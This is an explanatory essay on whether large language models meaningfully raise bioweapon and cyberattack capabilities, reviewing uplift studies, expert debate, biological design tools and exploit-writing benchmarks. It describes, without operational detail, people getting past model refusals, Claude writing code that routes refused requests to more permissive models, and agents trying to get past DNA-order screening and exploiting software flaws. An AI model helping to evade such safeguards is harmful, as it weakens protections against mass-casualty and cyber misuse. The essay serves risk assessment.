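# Do large language models meaningfully raise bioweapon and cyberattack capabilities?

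## What "uplift" means and who says AI models provide it

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large collections of text and can answer technical questions, draft plans and write working computer code. Since about 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have argued over whether these abilities make the models useful to people who want to build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Textbooks, search engines and older hacking tools already offer much of the same material, so the argument is mostly about what a model adds to those sources.

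Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with "public tools alone" as the comparison. Uplift can't be measured from a model's output alone, because even a flawless explanation of a dangerous procedure gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same explanation in an afternoon of searching.

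### Four choices behind any figure

Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is what the person can use without the model, such as a search engine, a library or last year's chatbot. A weak baseline makes the model look more powerful. In biology, even a fair baseline is hard to set. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) point to uncertain data, conditions that vary from place to place, and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and struggle to write down.

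Measured uplift also depends on who receives the help. Novice uplift is help to people without training in the field, and expert uplift is help to people who already have it. State weapons programmes are a separate case because they have their own money and staff. Gupta and colleagues tested near-novices. For most of their study, they excluded people with no relevant science background, who could not act on the guidance, and trained specialists, who in their view could plan an attack without a model. This design suits a company asking whether its product creates new attackers, but it would show no uplift from a model that saved a trained virologist six months of work.

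Uplift also depends on which outcome is considered, whether a correct answer, a written plan, a completed task or an actual attack. Researchers can test the first two cheaply. In biology, a completed task may be *in silico*, meaning done on a computer, or wet-lab work, done by hand with biological materials, which costs far more to test. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Cyberattacks are easier to study because researchers can test an agent on a practice network, while no one can run the equivalent test with a biological weapon. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Researchers watch whether it finds a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the software, and writes an exploit, a working method of using that flaw to break in.

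Finally, someone has to decide how large a gain counts as meaningful. Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring scale. AI companies make a similar judgment when they set a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access).

### Why a doubling can mean one attack or a hundred

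Suppose that 1,000 people try to carry out some attack each year. If 0.1% succeed without a model, there is one success a year, and a model that doubles the rate adds one more. If 10% succeed without a model, doubling the rate adds 100. A study would report the same relative uplift in both cases. With *N* attempts and a success rate that rises from *p₀* to *p₁*, the number of extra successes is *N*(*p₁* − *p₀*). A model may also lead more people to try. If the number of attempts and the 0.1% success rate both double, successes rise from one to four a year.

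The harm each successful attack does matters as much as the number of successes. If each of the 100 extra attacks killed ten people, they would cause 1,000 deaths a year. A single extra success that started a pandemic and killed a million people would cause as many deaths as a thousand years of those attacks. Low success rates therefore do little to reassure people who worry about bioweapons. Concern about cyberattacks rests more on their number, since there are many attempts and most successes do limited damage.

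There is little real data for estimating *p₀*, so any starting figure is a judgment. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. A database that Gupta and colleagues used lists 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent. Of these, 23 ended in use and none caused 100 or more casualties. By the usual rule of thumb, zero in 89 is still compatible with a true rate of around 3% for attacks of that size, and it gives no rate for pandemics. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which deals with lone actors and very small groups who try to cause an epidemic, defends putting numbers on such judgments because doing so makes clear which premises the experts disagree about.

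### Expert-level instructions without uplift

The Amazon study, from July 2026, shows how much the quality of a model's output can differ from the uplift it provides. Its 527 participants each played a fictional attacker with a fixed budget and wrote an attack plan in one of the four weapon categories. One group used ordinary web search, and another had an unreleased model from the start. A crossover group wrote a plan with web search on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, so the researchers could separately measure how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Specialists who did not know which plans had involved the model then scored them for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

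The specialists rated the instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological ones. All four figures exceeded the study's 10% threshold, but the team confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Although the chemical plans had the highest share of expert-level ratings, they showed no gain in technical quality over web search that met the study's test.

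These findings are consistent because the expert-level rating describes only the model-assisted plans, while uplift means that those plans were better than the ones people wrote with a search engine. A report that a model "performs at expert level" on weapons questions therefore doesn't show whether it provides uplift.

The negative findings also need care. A model counted as providing uplift only if it helped with both creating and revising plans, so one that helped with only one of these would not count. With about 45 people in each group and a correction for the many measures tested, the study could have missed moderate effects. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the success scores are specialists' guesses about what would have happened. Amazon says it added safeguards after the radiological result and that the model then stayed below the thresholds when retested.

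### Marginal risk, and the trouble with choosing a baseline

Uplift concerns a person. The matching idea for society is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to the risk that already exists from other tools and sources. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around it for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. A developer cannot recall such a model or see what people do with it, and users can train its refusals away. The framework has six steps, which the paper applies to the automated search for software vulnerabilities:

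1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from single hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run the same kinds of tools, pay outsiders who report flaws, and put several layers of protection around a system.
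4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models for this purpose.
5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against. Defenders can use language models as well.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis took for granted that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the offense-defense balance (whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more) would not shift dramatically.

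On this basis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, including one on biological weapons and one on cyberattacks, and found six incomplete. They concluded only that those studies had not shown an added risk, which leaves open whether one exists. The framework has no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks or to account for unforeseen dangers.

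Two of the researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, have since developed their views on both biological and cyber risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They concluded that the main defences have to be outside the model, which for biological weapons means at the points where people obtain materials. By September 2026 they had revised their view of how fast cyber risk was growing. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they call cyberoffense an urgent risk, think it plausible that more capable agents will upset the offense-defense balance, and admit that they underestimated how fast abilities in this area could improve. The assumption that failed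 was one they had written down under the sixth step.

The framework lets an analyst compare a new model with existing technology or with other models, and the choice can determine the conclusion. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, says Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about laboratory work with human pathogens. That is far above the median for expert biologists, which is below 31%. It was also the highest score among 13 open models, but the top five were within one percentage point of each other. Reflection AI used the comparison with other models, along with other tests, and rated Beam's added biological risk as limited.

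The company also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial doesn't quite support that conclusion, because no group worked with a search engine alone. It does suggest that most novices made no progress with either model, and it gives no sign that Beam is more helpful than a model anyone can already download.

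That may be the right comparison for a decision about release, because withholding Beam would not take Kimi K3 off anyone's computer. But it can miss increases in risk that build up over time. If ten releases in a row each raised an attacker's chances by 7% over the one before, those chances would roughly double, even though every developer could fairly call its own contribution small.

### The case for concern as four premises

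The argument that models make attacks more likely needs all of the following to hold, at least in part:

1. Missing knowledge or skill stops many would-be attackers.
2. Models supply knowledge or skill that search does not.
3. That help carries through to completed attacks.
4. Defences do not cancel it.

Better advice changes little if attackers mostly lack materials, money or the wish to kill at random. The Belfer Center traces the biological risk to the combination of frontier models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing. A related worry is the biological design tool, an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or genomes. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that such tools do specialised jobs, such as predicting a protein's structure, that differ from what a chatbot does.

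The premise about defences can also be true only temporarily. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, especially where software is easy to patch. But they say "a few years of constant hacks" may come first, because cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are much slower to fix.

### Who defends and who rejects them

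Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, leads the International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts. In the interim edition of May 2024, Bengio's panel found no clear evidence that models helped malicious people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. The February 2026 edition reports that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) describes the year between the last two editions as a fundamental shift. Bengio's panel now takes seriously the idea that models provide more help than internet search, but the companies' inability to rule out such help does not show that it would carry through to an attack.

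Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, warned in his Nobel banquet speech that December that people might soon use AI to create "terrible new viruses". In a podcast interview in June 2025, he added that this no longer took a very skilled molecular biologist. These claims are about AI making up for missing skill and about completed attacks. They are Hinton's judgment and are not based on a trial.

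Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, has focused on what models offer beyond search. In 2023 he listed bioterrorism among the catastrophic risks of AI, and he has kept that view as his evidence has grown. In April 2025 he and Laura Hiscott argued in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* that models could now give the kind of practical troubleshooting advice that used to require an experienced colleague.

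The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. In an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024, he cited a trial by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, as showing that current models did not make it easier to find recipes for biological weapons. He said models repeat public data, "which means you can get it from Google." He allowed that future systems were "a different story", but expected defences to stay ahead because well-meaning users would have better AI than malicious ones.

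LeCun has conceded a little of his argument without changing his conclusion. In a 2026 speech at UN Open Source Week, reproduced in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he called the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons "very widely overstated" and described models as good at storing knowledge and repeating it. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he said models can invent new things "a little bit" because a computer can check the result. That exception matters more than he acknowledges, because finding and exploiting software flaws is largely a coding problem and an attacker can check immediately whether an exploit works. His old reply that everything is on Google is therefore weakest for cyberattacks. He still opposes restricting access. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that in June he compared a US block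 on foreign use of Anthropic's most advanced models to banning the printing press.

Meta itself has shifted more. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that any discussion of harm should start with whether a model can do more damage than information people can quickly find through Google. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta now measures uplift too under its safety framework, against a baseline that Gupta and colleagues give as textbooks, the internet and existing AI. That baseline is higher than Google alone, and it rises as developers release new models.

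Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, objects on different grounds. In June 2024, during the campaign over the California AI safety bill SB 1047, he argued that safety is a property of applications, not of the underlying technology, and compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a bomb. Someone can accept that a model gives some uplift and still agree with Ng that the law should address how the model is used.

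The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the same bill, but its co-founder Marc Andreessen had already agreed in *Why AI Will Save the World*, from June 2023, that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. In December 2025 the firm included protection against catastrophic cyber and national-security risks in its proposals for federal AI law. It therefore disagrees with Hinton and Bengio less about whether models help attackers than about whether defences can keep up and who should bear the cost of strengthening them.

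## Biological weapons: do better answers lead to success in the laboratory?

Researchers have often tested how well models answer biology questions, but they have tested much less often what people can do in a laboratory with those answers. The early studies measured only the quality of answers and written plans.

### From a classroom exercise to controlled trials

In 2023 the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and his group asked students without scientific training to question chatbots about how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named candidate pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). No group tried the same exercise with a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. Esvelt later ran a small comparison in which biologists assessed an unfamiliar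 biological danger. Those with a model did slightly worse, partly because it gave them false information.

In the RAND trial that LeCun cited in January 2024, fifteen teams of three planned fictional attacks, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. The difference between the two groups' scores could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.64), and none of the plans looked likely to succeed. Partway through, RAND added a team with long experience of language models, because other teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' refusals. This team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. RAND concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than its access to a model. The result could also mean that chatbots help people who know how to use them, but one team is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

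OpenAI's trial, also from early 2024, had 100 participants, half with doctorates and half students. They worked alone, with or without GPT-4, to find the information needed for one fictional scenario, and OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift". Critics objected to the statistics. Because testing several outcomes raises the chance of a fluke, OpenAI required stronger evidence for each one. Walsh (2024) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the gain would have been statistically significant without that correction. The correction is a standard way to avoid false alarms, but missing a real effect may be the worse mistake in a safety study.

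Walsh also thought both organisations had overstated their results. RAND announced that models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by non-state groups, but it had tested only whether they improved a plan.

### How much of the skill is tacit?

The best-known reason for doubting that a better plan leads to a weapon is tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by working together over years. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, made this argument in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She found that some state and terrorist programmes had money, materials and published methods but struggled because they lacked these skills. If she is right, a chatbot would be of limited help, because it mostly supplies information and these programmes were short of skills rather than information.

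In October 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, published a reply called *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, in which Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating all laboratory skill as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to follow a procedure in order and recognise common failures in weeks to months. By their estimate, only expert judgment, such as diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented, takes years, and they argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that about 7,500 students enter an international genetic engineering competition each year.

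Most of those students had teachers, but a lone attacker would not. The figures also complicate the concern about novices, because a great many people already have basic laboratory skills and biological attacks remain very rare. Much of the protection must therefore come from something other than a lack of skill, such as how few people want to carry out an attack. A model that taught the basics would matter mainly for the small number of people who want to attack but lack the skill. An experiment can test whether a model can teach those basics.

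### Four times as accurate on a computer, no clear gain at the bench

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to design and coding problems that took up to 13 hours. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from the first half of 2025. Answers from participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those from participants with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

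Experts had taken four of the eight sets without AI, and novices with models outscored them on three of those four. That comparison probably favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. It is more telling that the models working alone often outscored the novices using them, which means the novices were failing to ask for, or to accept, the best help available. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

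In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation Active Site followed 153 people with minimal experience as they worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. Staff gave participants goals and a list of supplies but no instructions. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biology requests, so those filters can't explain the outcome.

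Four of the 77 people with models finished all three core tasks, against five of the 76 without. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Because so few people finished all three tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks after the fact. They estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to a chance about two and a half times as high.

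If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of finishing all three by about 2.7. The count of four against five shows no such increase, but nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates it observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably concludes only that the models of mid-2025 probably had no large effect.

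The two studies don't contradict each other, because one measured the accuracy of answers and the other measured finished laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that better answers didn't lead to success in the laboratory because novices often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong or work out what to ask next. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because they needed to see how someone handles cells. Over the eight weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with about ten people, was too small to show whether models improve laboratory work.

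### Bad hands or bad advice?

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND tested the obvious explanation for the Active Site trial's results, that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. They used the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. The task starts on a computer, where participants choose pieces of DNA from a set and a method for joining them. A model ought to be useful for this sort of work. The original team had counted 56 people in the model group as asking for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, so it looked as if most had a good design but couldn't carry it out.

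Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. Their recount follows the model group through the task:

| Stage reached | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial with access to models | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
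| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who asked for materials and failed, 31 had a design that could not have worked. Excluding them leaves 29 people, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the original rate. In the chats, the models often gave incorrect advice, so the trial's null result partly reflects mistakes the models made in 2025.

The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because people with a bad design might have failed in the laboratory even with a good one. The 29 people who had a workable design may also have been more careful than the others. If better advice had given all 60 a workable design and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be a real improvement on one of the three core tasks, but a large practical obstacle would remain, since 17 of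 the 29 failed even with a workable design. We also can't tell from the recount how far ahead of the internet group the model users would have been, because the 41% describes only people who had models.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current models. Only repeating it with newer models would show how much the corrected advice helps people complete laboratory work.

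The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had already seen the same weakness. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes models that could find DNA sequences in online databases but were poor at putting a whole design together in the right order. They were much better at writing procedures. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for a virology task, compared with people using the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Reading this as 4.7 times the probability would exaggerate the difference. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% in the model group. AISI checked its scoring by having people carry out some model-written procedures in a real laboratory, which goes further than asking experts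 to rate them.

AISI also found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about why an experiment had failed. It says that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures or comparison group for that claim. In the Active Site trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. Heavy use could be a result of success as well as a cause, because people whose experiments are going well have more to ask about.

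Test questions may be part of the problem. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI is concerned that tests built from the tidy images in scientific papers miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work.

### What trained scientists use models for

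A person who already works with viruses can more easily notice a wrong answer and ask a precise question. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to gain more from a model than complete novices do. They think specialists will mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. They cite a demonstration in which junior researchers successfully edited genes with CRISPR-GPT, a set of AI agents that helped plan the work. Controlled laboratory trials have so far concentrated on novices, so there is little evidence of how much trained people gain.

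Some evidence of real use comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. It describes five cases in which scientists evaded the company's regional blocks and used its Claude models for research that could also serve a weapons programme. The amount of help varied a great deal:

- A platform serving dozens of life scientists sent Claude a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests. The platform's developer then built a way to send refused questions to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of that code. Claude also later helped edit the group's research papers.
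- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a virus with pandemic potential adapts to mammals. The filters restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models. The company describes the help as mainly clerical, covering data analysis and study design.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how certain viruses evade immunity. It took about an hour and included the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics.
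- A researcher built a catalogue of animal toxins and a system for designing new ones, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines.
- A researcher in a national programme used Claude to redesign toxins, and told it to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

The filters left both toxin projects largely alone, because Anthropic designed them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons of mass casualty.

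Anthropic writes of the researchers, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It reasons that the same work can lead to a weapon or a vaccine, and that a model has access only to the questions. For instance, the virus application that Opus 5 drafted proposed to study how removing a gene weakens the virus. The company was troubled by the context, including a military research institute, efforts to hide the work and the request for vagueness. Some of this is weak evidence, since a scientist in a blocked country has to evade the block to use Claude for any purpose. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

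The cases show that trained scientists will go to some trouble to get this help, and that a current model can do substantial parts of their paperwork and planning. They don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have produced without Claude. The only account of the cases comes from Anthropic, which says they are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

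### Biological design tools, and agents that run them

Biosecurity researchers used to divide the risk from AI into two kinds, as Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Chatbots "raise the floor" by giving novices access to existing knowledge, and design tools "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design pathogens more dangerous than those found in nature.

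In their 2025 report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the US National Academies concluded that existing AI tools could design fairly simple things such as toxins, but not a new virus from scratch. The data needed to train a tool for that did not exist, and someone would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory. Later that year, researchers used AI design tools to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. These were variations on a known virus, and Chan and colleagues note that a new genetic sequence is not necessarily dangerous. To cause a pandemic, a virus would also have to spread between people, make them ill and evade their immunity. They report that no published study has yet shown an AI-designed human pathogen that works in the laboratory.

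Agents weaken the division between floor and ceiling, because someone who cannot run a specialist tool can ask an agent to run it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three jobs: designing pieces of DNA, getting past DNA suppliers' checks on orders, and programming a laboratory robot. Every model beat the median of experienced biologists, who had up to five hours per job and no AI. The models were weakest at getting past suppliers' checks, for which there is no published method, and several of the newest models refused to try.

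The team then tested the approach on a real robot. An older OpenAI model wrote the instructions, while a person described the robot's layout and passed back any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. This matters for the tacit-knowledge argument because a robot that handles liquids reduces the need for manual skill. Someone would still have to obtain the robot and the materials, and notice when an experiment had gone wrong. OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-6.2, which Turner (2026) excerpts in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, include a longer laboratory workflow that the model carries out on its own, but only in simulation and with harmless organisms.

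Agents may also be able to build design tools. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (October 2026) asked four coding agents to recreate parts of three published tools. Each agent had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, no internet access, and either the tool's scientific paper or just its abstract. All four roughly matched a molecule-design tool whose code is private, even when given only the abstract. The best agent also beat a well-known protein-design tool on the researchers' score. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, and one submitted a lookup table of known protein structures instead. The two successful reconstructions cost less than $20 per attempt on average.

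Keeping a simple tool's code private therefore offers little protection. The agents had to match each tool on only one score, though, and they may have remembered some public code from their training. They also received the original training data, which is often the expensive part. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train, while the public data behind it took decades and about $12 billion to collect. They think a shortage of data probably limits harmful tools more than a shortage of programmers does, but they expect this to vary between biological problems in ways that are hard to predict.

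## Cyberattacks: how much faster, wider and more skilled do models make them?

Cyber uplift is easier to observe than biological uplift because the whole attack takes place on computers. An attacker can try thousands of times, a failed try may cost a few dollars, and the model can do the work itself instead of explaining it to someone in a laboratory. Attackers who use a company's model also leave records that the company can read, but those records, like Anthropic's biology cases, have no comparison group.

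### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic measures cyber uplift by speed, scale and depth. Speed is how quickly an attacker gets from choosing a target to stealing its data. Scale is how many targets the attacker can handle. Depth is how far the attacker gets into a victim's systems and how difficult a task they can manage. Scale raises the number of attempts, and depth raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Speed can raise both, because a faster attacker reaches more systems before their owners install a fix.

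A model may advise a person who does the work, carry out steps that a person directs, or run an operation alone once someone has named a target. More autonomy doesn't always mean more uplift. An agent that attacks thousands of computers unsupervised adds little if a simple script can already do the same. A chatbot that only gives advice could add much more if it helps a mediocre hacker complete the one step they could never get past.

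### Did the 2024 agents hack, or look up the answer?

In April 2024 Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on GPT-4 could break into real software by itself (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). The group recreated systems with 15 known flaws in an isolated environment, then gave the agent a description of each flaw and five tries at it. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once, and 40% of its tries succeeded. Nine other models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw, although it correctly identified a third of them.

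The agent could also search the web. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long. He thought GPT-4 had probably found and used existing code. When he gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions without web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits included. Kang's group had withheld its prompts and the agent's output, so Rohlf couldn't check what the agent had done.

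Rohlf's objection is that a person with a search engine could have found most of the same exploits, and he warned against confusing "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI." That is a good argument against uplift in depth, but it doesn't rule out uplift in speed or scale. Fang and colleagues put the cost of a successful exploit at $8.80, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. At about a third of the price, an attacker can afford more routine work, though the half hour was an estimate and an expert copying a public exploit might need less.

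In the group's next paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) blocked web searches. A planning agent explored each website and passed work to agents that specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Together, the agents exploited 42% of 14 flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended, within five tries. A single agent without descriptions of the flaws exploited about half as many.

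A "zero-day" flaw is usually one that is not yet publicly known. *AutoPentest* (2025) questions Zhu and colleagues' use of the term because, by its account, their prompts included official descriptions of the flaws. Zhu and colleagues say that only a comparison agent received those descriptions, but they did give their agents documents chosen to be relevant to the flaws.

Later experiments have made most of this exchange outdated. Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, asked two agents to exploit a flaw that had no public exploit. The agents had to read the source code and experiment, and they solved most of his challenges in less than an hour.

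### What Mythos Preview added

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It limited access to selected companies and open-source developers through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could start fixing their software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of apparently serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

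Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same task. Some Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is some evidence that the model helps novices write exploits, although engineers at an AI company know far more about software than most people do.

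The security firm AISLE replied within two days. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the firm isolated the code behind two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and asked small, cheap models to assess it. All eight models found the flagship flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one small model recovered the full reasoning. Fort concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the opposite one.

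The score of eight out of eight on AISLE's first test is weak evidence that the models can tell vulnerable code from safe code, because a model that called everything vulnerable would also have scored perfectly. A reader gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the original and the repaired code. All six found the original flaw every time, but only one recognised the repair every time.

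False alarms are a serious problem when a model searches a large program for flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten contain a flaw. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags a fifth of the rest produces about 2,000 false alarms, and someone has to check them.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also objects that AISLE gave the small models detailed context and hints. AISLE partly answered this with a second experiment. *System Over Model* reports that small models repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw when they scanned code without being given hand-picked extracts, and that they also found new bugs, which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Fort had already said clearly that the first experiment did not show open models finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack by themselves.

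Finding a flaw and exploiting it are quite different abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit building, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months).

Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. When the model examined curl, a heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE therefore has a reasonable case on finding flaws, though Anthropic has the stronger case on exploiting them.

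Building exploits is still far from automatic. On *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 120, both with their safeguards turned off. *ExploitGym* estimates that 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of exploit it tests for, so Mythos Preview built roughly a quarter of the possible exploits.

### Whole attacks on practice networks

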